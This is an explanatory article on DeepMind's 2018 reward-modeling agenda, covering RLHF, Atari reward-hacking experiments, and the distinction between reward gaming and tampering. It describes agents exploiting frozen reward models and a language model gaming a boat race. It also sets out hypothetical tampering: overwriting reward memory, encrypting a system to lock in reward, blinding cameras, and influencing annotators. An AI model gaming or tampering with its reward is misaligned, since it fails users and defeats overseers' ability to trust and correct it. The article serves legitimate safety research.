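# Reward model exploitation in DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda: what it predicted and what experiments showed

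## What is a reward model, and what did DeepMind propose in 2018?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behaviour by predicting how people would judge it. Developers fit the network to human feedback and then train the AI system to raise its score, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it in training leading language models. The score is only an estimate of what people want, so training can lead to reward model exploitation, which is behaviour that raises the score while failing the user or doing harm.

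*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research agenda, centred on reward models, for building AI agents that do what their users intend. Most of its six authors worked at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. They expected agents to find and exploit errors in the reward model, and thought this might be the greatest weakness of the approach. Experiments have since tested that prediction and the agenda's suggested defences.

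### Tasks without a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it learns a rule such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

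The thermostat's reward is easy to specify because one line of code can compute it, and games already come with a score. Most useful tasks have no such ready measure of success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to turn sensor readings into a number, and it is not clear how. A simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what its owner wants. DeepMind made the same point in its blog post on the agenda, quoted in Vika's (2018) announcement, *New safety research agenda*, writing that the real world "does not come with built-in reward functions".

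People can still recognise a clean table. In principle, a person could watch the robot and give every reward, but modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to supervise. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and then provides the rewards in the person's place.

### The reward-modeling loop

Christiano and his co-authors, who came from OpenAI and DeepMind, built the version of the loop on which the agenda drew most directly. It maintains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and repeats four steps:

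1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the system records what happens.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the recordings and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Clips lasted one to two seconds, and an average judgement took three to five.
3. A standard supervised learning procedure fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
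4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the sum of the reward model's scores. The changed policy behaves differently, which supplies new clips for people to compare.

In practice these steps run at the same time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do repeated backflips. They saw no obvious way to write a reward function for this behaviour by hand.

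The third step needs a link between a person's choices and a numerical score. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reward model's scores summed over the first and the second clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if the person picked the second. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change its scores more. To account for human mistakes, Christiano and colleagues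 assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so clips worth 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. The comparisons determine how the clips people saw score relative to one another. For behaviour that nobody has compared, the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

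The same loop works for language models with a few changes. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the complete response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. People compare two responses to the same prompt. The policy starts from a language model that can already write, whereas the robot's policy started from random movements.

### Behaviour the reward model has not seen

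An online reward model is updated while the policy trains, using people's judgements of the policy's current behaviour. A frozen reward model gets no further feedback while the policy trains against it. Christiano and colleagues used an online reward model. In the early recipe for language models that Lambert describes, developers collected comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then used reinforcement learning against the finished model. By 2026, leading models went through many rounds of training.

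Freezing the reward model matters because the policy changes as it learns. Behaviour that the agent's current policy produces is on-policy, and behaviour the agent has not itself produced is off-policy. (Writers on language models often also count responses from an earlier version of the same model as on-policy.) Comparisons gathered at the start of training cover what the policy did then. Once the policy has changed, a frozen reward model has to score inputs unlike its training data. This is called distributional shift, and it is a problem because machine learning models generally give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to those they learned from.

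Leike and colleagues wanted the reward model to be accurate on the agent's current behaviour and also off-policy, on behaviour the agent doesn't currently produce. It could then steer the agent towards untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. The researchers thought distributional shift was a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a damaged policy if the reward model is intact. They wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would look like.

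For language models, researchers track how far the policy has moved with a quantity called the KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. If P is the trained policy and Q its starting point, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses x. Suppose the starting model chooses between two responses with equal probability and the trained policy picks the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the starting model had given that first response only a 1% chance, the same 90% would mean a divergence of 3.8. The measure thus rises steeply when the policy comes to favour responses that its starting point would almost never have written. Researchers often call it a distance, although it lacks some of the mathematical properties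 of one. It carries no information about whether the responses got better or worse. A large value does suggest that the reward model is now scoring text unlike the text it learned from, and as of 2026 most RLHF implementations subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to hold the policy near its starting point.

### The 2018 agenda

Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg published the agenda in November 2018. Krueger, from the research institute Mila in Montreal, was an intern at DeepMind at the time. Leike, Martic and Legg had worked on the 2017 experiments with Christiano. The six researchers aimed to solve what they called the agent alignment problem, the problem of creating agents that behave as the user intends. They limited the problem to one agent and one user, and left aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how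 to weigh different people's preferences.

Their proposal separates learning what to achieve (the reward model) from learning how to achieve it (the policy). They saw several practical advantages in this. The user can judge outcomes without working out which of the agent's actions led to them. Developers can put a more capable agent into the same setup. Anyone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is trying to do. The agenda also included feedback other than comparisons, such as demonstrations, numerical scores and examples of a desired end state.

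A suitable reward function exists in theory. It would reward the agent only when its history belongs to the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. Leike and colleagues used this argument to show that their ambition was coherent, then listed three possible obstacles in practice: a network might be unable to represent such a function, might need too much data to learn it, or might generalise incorrectly.

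DeepMind's agenda rested on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The researchers argued that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had already done well with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledged that existing models could be fooled by deliberately altered inputs and did poorly outside their training data, but thought these weaknesses were relevant to the assumption without contradicting it.

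The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. DeepMind's researchers noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as giving it, and suggested that also asking for an explanation would usually make evaluation easier again.

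Some outcomes are too technical or take too long for a person to judge unaided. For these, the agenda proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train an agent on a simpler task and then use it to help them evaluate a more capable agent on a harder one. For example, to train an agent that writes novels, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, so that the user need not read every draft in full. In the discussion under Vika's announcement, Leike described another arrangement in which one agent proposes a plan, a second points out its largest weakness, and a person decides how serious the weakness is. Paul Christiano replied that the idea fitted his own framework of iterated amplification, which builds up an agent's abilities in rounds, and that he understood DeepMind had reached it mostly independently. The agenda left open whether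 small mistakes by the assistants would grow from one round to the next.

DeepMind's 2018 agenda set out the questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling could scale. It described success as "not guaranteed" and cautioned against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Why a learned reward invites exploitation

The first assumption requires sufficient accuracy, but accuracy on average may not be enough. Suppose a reward model scores a thousand possible behaviours. It is exactly right about 999 of them, whose true values lie between 0 and 10, but gives a score of 15 to one that is worthless. Its average error is 0.015 points, which would look excellent in almost any test, but a policy that maximises the score will choose the worthless behaviour. More generally, optimising for the highest score can select behaviours that the model greatly overrates.

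Errors of this kind are most likely where the reward model has little or no data. One cause, which Leike and colleagues described, is that many modern networks extrapolate linearly far beyond their training data, so the estimated reward can head towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found spuriously high scores in a very small environment with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The agent that trained alongside the reward model mostly stayed there, so few comparisons came from the outer room and the scores for it were largely arbitrary. The researchers then froze the reward model and computed a new policy from its scores. Over repeated runs, some new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned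 close to nothing. A spuriously high score in the outer room could lead the new policy there, even though it had not visibly harmed the original agent.

In this toy setting, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, and McKinney and colleagues cautioned that failures in more complex tasks might have other causes. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a similar account for language models in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write that a high score goes along with real quality early in training, but that stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

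Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Here the policy gets better at raising the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, such as people's judgement of the new behaviour.

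## What had experiments shown before the agenda appeared?

The agenda drew on two sets of experiments by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, run largely on Atari video games. Games are useful for studying exploitation because they have a built-in score. The researchers could train an agent on a learned reward without showing it the score, then use the score to check how well it had played. A trusted measure used this way is called a gold reward. In both sets of experiments, some agents learned to get high reward from the reward model while playing badly, mainly when the reward model got no new feedback.

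### Pong with early feedback only

Christiano and colleagues tested the reward-modeling loop on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, such as keeping a pendulum upright. They blacked out the score on the game screen so that the reward model could not use it. Some runs used contractors' comparisons of clips. The contractors had a short guide to good and bad play in each game. In Pong, for example, hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle counted as good play and missing it counted as bad. Other runs used a synthetic annotator, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

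The method worked well on most tasks. After 700 comparisons by a person, the simulated robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched it. In most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse.

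The researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time, to find out which parts mattered. The Atari ablations used 5,500 synthetic comparisons and, with one small exception, three runs per game. Normally the system collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent and spread the rest over training. In one ablation it collected all 5,500 at the beginning, so the reward model never received feedback on anything the agent learned later. These agents performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

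Christiano and colleagues attributed this to distributional shift, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every rally, so early clips would show many lost points and hardly any won. Suppose the reward model learned that losing a point is worth −1 but not that winning one is worth +1. An agent that wins 21–0 and an agent that volleys forever would then both receive a total of 0, although their true rewards are 21 and 0. A reward model can therefore produce bizarre play by leaving out half of the goal, even if it doesn't score any behaviour too highly.

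The researchers concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". That was a broad conclusion to draw from three runs per game, and the endless volleys appeared only some of the time.

### Ensembles and the choice of clips

The reward model in these experiments was an ensemble of three networks, each trained separately on its own random sample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their normalised scores. The ensemble also helped to choose which clips people saw. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict which clip in each pair people would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough sign of uncertainty, and the researchers hoped people's answers would be most informative where the reward model was unsure.

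In one ablation, the system chose clips at random rather than by uncertainty, and on some tasks this worked better. Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude. In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) looked for the cause of these mixed results and found that the value of choosing clips by uncertainty depended on how many comparisons a task required and how often the agent produced informative behaviour.

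Another ablation replaced the ensemble with a single network. Clips could then no longer be chosen by disagreement between networks, so these runs also chose them at random. Isolating the effect of averaging requires comparing these runs with the ones that kept the ensemble but chose clips at random. Christiano and colleagues did not discuss that comparison, and because they measured how well the agents performed, it would not have shown whether averaging made exploitation less likely. The agents with early feedback give only a hint about this. The researchers listed no change for them except the timing of the feedback, so the three networks may still have been in place. If they were, averaging their scores did not prevent the endless volleys.

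### Nine games with demonstrations

A peer reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined this directly. It appeared four days before the agenda, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-authored both.

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An agent that starts with random moves rarely scores in these three, so the researchers also gave the agent recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then trained on a learned reward for 50 million steps. After every 100,000 steps, the system collected new comparisons and updated the reward model. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected before training on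 the learned reward began. Most experiments used a synthetic annotator and had three runs per setup, while those with human annotators had a single run.

With comparisons as well as recordings, agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The researchers also set their results beside those of agents that had trained on the game score itself:

| Game | Average score with learned reward | Average score with true reward |
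|---|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward led to lower scores in seven games, but this test put it at a disadvantage because the synthetic annotator judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. A lower score also does not necessarily mean that the agent exploited the learned reward. Comparisons between clips convey the size of a reward poorly, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots enemies and brings divers to the surface, the agent never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons did not capture how much more a full load of divers was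 worth than a few more enemies.

### The frozen-model test

The scores in the table come from agents that trained alongside their reward models. To judge the reward models separately, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage because its reward model was fully trained from the first step, whereas the original agent had started with one that had had little training.

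The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents with online feedback in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one run for each of these three games, and in each the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reprinted a plot from this test in the agenda as their concrete example of gaming a reward model.

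This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the Pong volleys. The Pong reward model had been trained only on a beginner's play. The frozen models had been trained on comparisons collected throughout training, including comparisons of skilled play, and another agent had just reached a good score using each one. They still contained errors that a new agent could find. But the score collapsed in only three of the nine games, the ones the researchers had added because they were hard to explore.

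Ibarz and colleagues used a single network for each reward model in this test. They would have liked to choose clips by uncertainty, but using an ensemble to estimate it had worked no better than choosing at random and had slowed the updates, so they dropped the ensemble. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether averaging several networks would have resisted exploitation.

The frozen-model test took up only half a page of the paper, as McKinney and colleagues noted when they repeated it in simpler settings in 2023. Besides the two-room environment, they used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each. In HalfCheetah, longer training between rounds made the original agents run better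 but the new agents perform worse. McKinney and colleagues suspected that the comparisons had come to consist mostly of good running, which made the reward model less useful for training a beginner. They did not find the same trend in the two-room environment. They argued that an agent's good behaviour during joint training does not prove that its reward model is sound.

### Rewards at the wrong moment

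Ibarz and colleagues checked how well the learned reward agreed with the game score over intervals of 25 and 1,000 steps. With synthetic comparisons, the two generally agreed well over long intervals and less closely over short ones. They attributed the exploitation to the weaker agreement over short intervals, because in some games an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong time.

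The reward model can get the timing of rewards wrong because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum of the rewards within each 25-step clip. Suppose a game gives a point for picking up a key. The reward model might instead give its point one step earlier, when the character stands next to the key. As long as every character that reaches the key also picks it up, nearly every clip has the same total under both rules, so the comparisons don't reveal the error. A new agent may then learn to step up to the key, step back and step up again, earning a point from the reward model each time but none from the game.

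With online feedback, clips of the agent repeatedly approaching the key can reach the annotator. Suppose one clip contains three approaches and another contains nothing of interest. The game score is zero in both, so a synthetic annotator rates them equal. The reward model gives them totals of 3 and 0 and predicts a 95% preference for the first. For a tie, the training penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible choices, which is 1.55 here (ignoring the allowance for random mistakes). Equal totals would reduce the penalty to 0.69, so training pushes the reward for approaching the key towards zero. Ibarz and colleagues likened this process to adversarial training, in which developers correct a model on inputs that fool it.

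The correction can begin only once the trick appears in the clips. Under the fullest schedule, the system collected roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps early in training and about 5 (ten clips) at the end. It drew clips at random, so a trick that filled a tenth of the agent's play late in training would appear in about one clip per round of 100,000 steps. A trick that filled only a hundredth would appear about once every ten rounds, or a million steps. Human annotators added a further delay because they labelled clips only about once every twelve rounds.

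### How much online feedback prevented

Ibarz and colleagues reported finding persistent reward hacking, their term for such exploitation, only when the feedback was frozen. They took this to suggest that human feedback throughout training effectively prevents it in Atari games. Exploitation also occurred with online feedback, but it did not last. In some runs, the game score fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the annotations contained mistakes.

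The evidence for the role of a person is weaker than the conclusion implies, because the annotator in most runs was a program with access to the true score. When this program was shown a clip of a trick, it could not be fooled into preferring that clip. One reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018), which published the paper, called this reliance on synthetic feedback the largest concern. Another asked whether such a program was a reasonable stand-in for a person, who might struggle to tell a clip worth 23 points from one worth 24. The racing game Enduro supports this concern because its points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the synthetic annotator could prefer one of two almost identical clips because of a single point.

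Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games, and better in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, where their reward models did not match the game score even though the annotators gave feedback throughout training. The annotators were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning, told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

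Some of the trouble came from human annotators mislabelling between 5% and 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the synthetic comparisons at similar rates, most games suffered little, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge fell significantly. The annotators also tried to encourage behaviour they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips where the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also tended to favour clips where an agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

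In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore sometimes benefit from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues classed this as a mismatch between what the annotator wanted to teach and what the game rewards. Measured against the game score, however, the agent was exploiting a learned reward, and online feedback did not stop it. Showing an annotator more clips of dropped balls will not correct the behavior if the annotator keeps rewarding hits.

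Human evaluators can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the work with Christiano, described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

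## What exactly did the agenda predict about exploitation?

When the agenda appeared, the frozen-model test had just shown agents exploiting learned rewards in three Atari games. Leike and colleagues treated this as a case of reward hacking, their term for the broader problem of an agent getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They reported observations, raised possibilities and open questions, and suggested remedies, but gave no numbers or dates. Some of their statements are compatible with almost any result, so testing the agenda requires working out what each statement predicts.

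### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the reward function mistakenly gives a high reward to unwanted behaviour, and the agent exploits the mistake. The reward process runs as its developers built it. Leike and colleagues used the frozen Atari reward models as their example. Nothing interfered with these models, but they gave high scores to bad play.

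In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The agenda names four possible targets: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations that the reward model scores, the code that implements the reward model, and the memory location that stores the resulting reward. Its example is Super Mario World, a video game with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. In theory, an agent could use the bug to give itself a higher score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) labelled a similar example "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent that uses it to raise the score is hypothetical.

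The agenda took its categories of tampering from *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), which illustrates them mostly with imagined cases. In one, a program that maintains a computer system notices that a value in memory always matches its own reward. It raises the value far beyond the normal range and then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. In another, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

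Leike and colleagues separated reward gaming from reward tampering because the two may need different solutions. A more accurate reward model removes opportunities for gaming, but it does not help if the agent can overwrite the model's output. Preventing tampering may require developers to protect the reward model's software and hardware, and the feedback that trains it.

The boundary between gaming and tampering is less clear than the two examples suggest. Everitt and Hutter imagined a factory robot that puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register the job as done. They classed this as corrupting the observation, which would make it tampering. But the camera and the code still work, and the agenda counts inputs crafted to fool the reward model as gaming. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agenda's source for the term "reward gaming",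 also defined it more broadly, including agents that introduce errors into the reward function as well as agents that exploit existing ones.

Researchers still use the 2017 tasks, which take place on small grids. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of them to language models. In a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, repeatedly collecting its reward instead of completing laps. This is gaming in the agenda's sense. In a task about watering tomatoes, the same model earned an average reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it did the job. Çağatan and Zhao thought this was consistent with exploiting the observations, which is closer to tampering.

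Some of this behaviour may have occurred because the prompts did not explain the goal of either task. To check, Çağatan and Zhao instructed another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that a reasoning version of the model had reached without the instruction. The rewards in these tasks are fixed rules written by people, so the results illustrate the distinction but are not evidence about learned reward models.

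### Loopholes and creative solutions

Leike and colleagues thought reward hacking was difficult to prevent partly because developers have to tell loopholes apart from desirable creativity. Penalising all unusual behaviour would discourage both. They wanted agents to find unexpected solutions like move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

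*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post co-written by Leike and Legg, compares AlphaGo's move 37 with a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it. Both agents found a surprising way to earn reward, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, whereas a high bottom face was only a rough description of a stacked block. Krakovna and colleagues placed such solutions on a spectrum and wrote that they had no objective way to distinguish them.

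Researchers can't use a learned reward model's own score to determine whether a surprising behaviour is a loophole, because the score may be wrong. Experiments on exploitation therefore need a gold reward, a separate standard for judging behaviour, and their results are only as reliable as that standard. The Atari researchers could use the game score. For a novel or a business plan, the only available standard may be human judgement, which could also be mistaken.

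### Solvable in principle, uncertain in practice

Leike and colleagues' central claim about gaming is that such problems are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", but that whether developers can do this in practice is a major open question and perhaps the main weakness of the approach.

The first part rests on the agenda's argument that a suitable reward function exists. The agenda adds that even a lookup table could learn the correct rewards, given unlimited data of the right kind and enough capacity. This argument does not cover a reward model that is good but imperfect, which is the only kind developers can expect to have.

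Skalse, Howe and colleagues, including agenda co-author David Krueger, studied that case mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They called a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the true reward's expected total. They showed that this is a very strong condition. When policies may choose their actions at random, a substitute that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

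For example, suppose an excellent summary is worth 2 to the user, an adequate one 1 and a useless one 0, while the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. The model ranks the summaries correctly and overrates only the excellent one. A policy that always writes adequate summaries gets 1 on both scales. A policy that writes an excellent summary 40% of the time and a useless one otherwise averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on the reward model's scale and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on the user's. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the reward model's score but makes the user worse off.

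In the same example, always writing excellent summaries is the best policy by both measures, so training that went far enough would do no harm in the end. The theorem shows that harmful ways to raise the score almost always exist, but whether training will find them, and how much damage they would do, are questions for experiments.

Leike and colleagues noted that agents had learned successfully from learned rewards in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated movement tasks, and took this as a sign that reward gaming can be avoided in practice. In all of these domains, a short program can check whether the agent succeeded. They offered no comparable evidence for the complex tasks the agenda was meant to reach, such as writing a novel or running a business.

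#### Inputs that fool the reward model

One possible source of gaming is that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are altered, often very slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Leike and colleagues suggested that in a complex enough environment, an agent might learn to produce such inputs for its reward model. They also noted that this would be harder than attacking an image classifier, where researchers can usually change any pixel. An agent has to produce the misleading observation through its own actions. An Atari agent, for example, can only change the picture by playing the game.

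This obstacle is much smaller for language models. The reward model scores the response itself, and the policy chooses every word of it.

#### More capable agents

The agenda also discusses how the difficulty of alignment depends on the task and the agent. More complex tasks require the agent to know more about what the user wants. An agent with a web browser can do more than a single robot arm, and cleaning a room offers more chances to cause damage than choosing music. Developers can make an agent more capable, for example, by training it for longer, giving it a larger network or letting it plan further ahead.

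Leike and colleagues thought that a more capable agent might be more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but might also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. Since either result would fit their view, it is more a question than a prediction. Researchers could test it by training weaker and stronger policies against the same reward model and comparing their gold rewards.

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues emphasized the danger more. They argued that when a task specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss, so specifying the task correctly could become more important as algorithms improve.

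### Tampering and software design

Leike and colleagues were less worried about tampering. They called the existing examples somewhat contrived and wrote that tampering "may or may not be a problem in practice", depending on how carefully developers follow good software design principles. One flaw they said to avoid was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

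Good software design can protect the reward model's code and the memory that holds the reward, but it does less to protect the other two targets on the agenda's list. A robot can block its own camera without touching any code, and an agent can influence the people who give the feedback. So the agenda's condition is narrower than its description of tampering, although Leike and colleagues wrote in the same passage that the feedback might need protection too.

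Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that current agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but expected the problem to become more common as agents grew more capable.

### The proposed remedies

The agenda describes ten approaches to five challenges. Reward hacking is one of the challenges. The others are the amount of feedback required, distributional shift (under "feedback distribution" in the table), outcomes so costly that the agent must never cause them, and the reward-result gap, in which an agent fails to do what even a correct reward model rewards. Leike and colleagues matched approaches to challenges as follows:

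| Approach | Amount of feedback | Feedback distribution | Reward hacking | Unacceptable outcomes | Reward-result gap |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Online feedback | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Off-policy feedback | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Leveraging existing data | ✓ | | | | |
| Hierarchical feedback | ✓ | | | | |
| Natural language | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Model-based RL | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Side-constraints | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
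| Adversarial training | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Uncertainty estimates | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Inductive bias | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Five approaches are meant to address reward hacking:

- Online feedback lets the user notice an exploit in the agent's current behaviour and correct the reward model. Ideally, the agent would help decide when it needs feedback, because constant supervision could be too expensive.
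- Off-policy feedback tells the reward model that an outcome is bad before the agent has ever caused it. The user might judge imagined scenarios or describe pitfalls in words.
- Model-based reinforcement learning gives the agent an explicit model of its environment, which it uses to plan. The agent can score a predicted future with its current reward model, and then it has nothing to gain from altering that model later.
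- Side-constraints block certain actions outright. A penalty of 10 won't deter an agent that expects to gain 50 from a loophole afterwards, but a blocked action never happens.
- Adversarial training uses other agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model. The user reviews the failures they find and adds them to the training data.

The argument for model-based reinforcement learning comes from work by Everitt and Hutter. Suppose an agent could set its reward to a million and then stop working. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, so it would rate this plan highly. A model-based agent instead predicts what would happen and applies its current reward function to those events. If that function rewards only finished work, the plan is worth nothing. Everitt and Hutter noted that such an agent could still gain by corrupting its observations. The method also leaves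 errors in the reward function uncorrected, so it helps against some kinds of tampering but does little against gaming.

Leike and colleagues also mentioned drawbacks of other approaches. Generated videos of imagined scenarios might leave out important details or make no sense to the people judging them. Side-constraints require people to understand which actions could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Adversarial training might work but require more human feedback than people can practically provide.

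#### Ensembles

Leike and colleagues did not mark uncertainty estimates as an approach to reward hacking. They expected the estimates to help choose informative situations for people to judge, and to let the agent ask a person or act cautiously when the reward model's uncertainty is high. They called ensembles a very strong baseline for estimating uncertainty, but wrote that handling unfamiliar situations reliably would require better estimates than deep learning could then provide.

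Uncertainty estimates are still indirectly connected to reward hacking. A reward model is most likely to make exploitable errors on unfamiliar inputs, and the agenda suggests using uncertainty to decide when online feedback is needed. An experiment in which an ensemble fails to stop exploitation would therefore be relevant to the agenda, but it wouldn't contradict anything in the reward-hacking column.

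In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already suggested combining several rewards, by taking their average or minimum, as a direct defence against reward hacking. They thought several rewards together might be harder to hack than one, but warned that some bad behaviour might fool all of them at once.

### What was forecast and what had already happened

Before Leike and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues had predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They also warned that a learned reward function could be vulnerable if it gave extremely high values in even one direction. They proposed, as one defence, training a fixed reward function in advance so that the agent could not influence it. They recognised that a reward function that stopped learning might have other vulnerabilities, and the frozen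 Atari reward models later did. Online feedback can correct errors that freezing leaves in place, but it also gives the agent a chance to influence the corrections.

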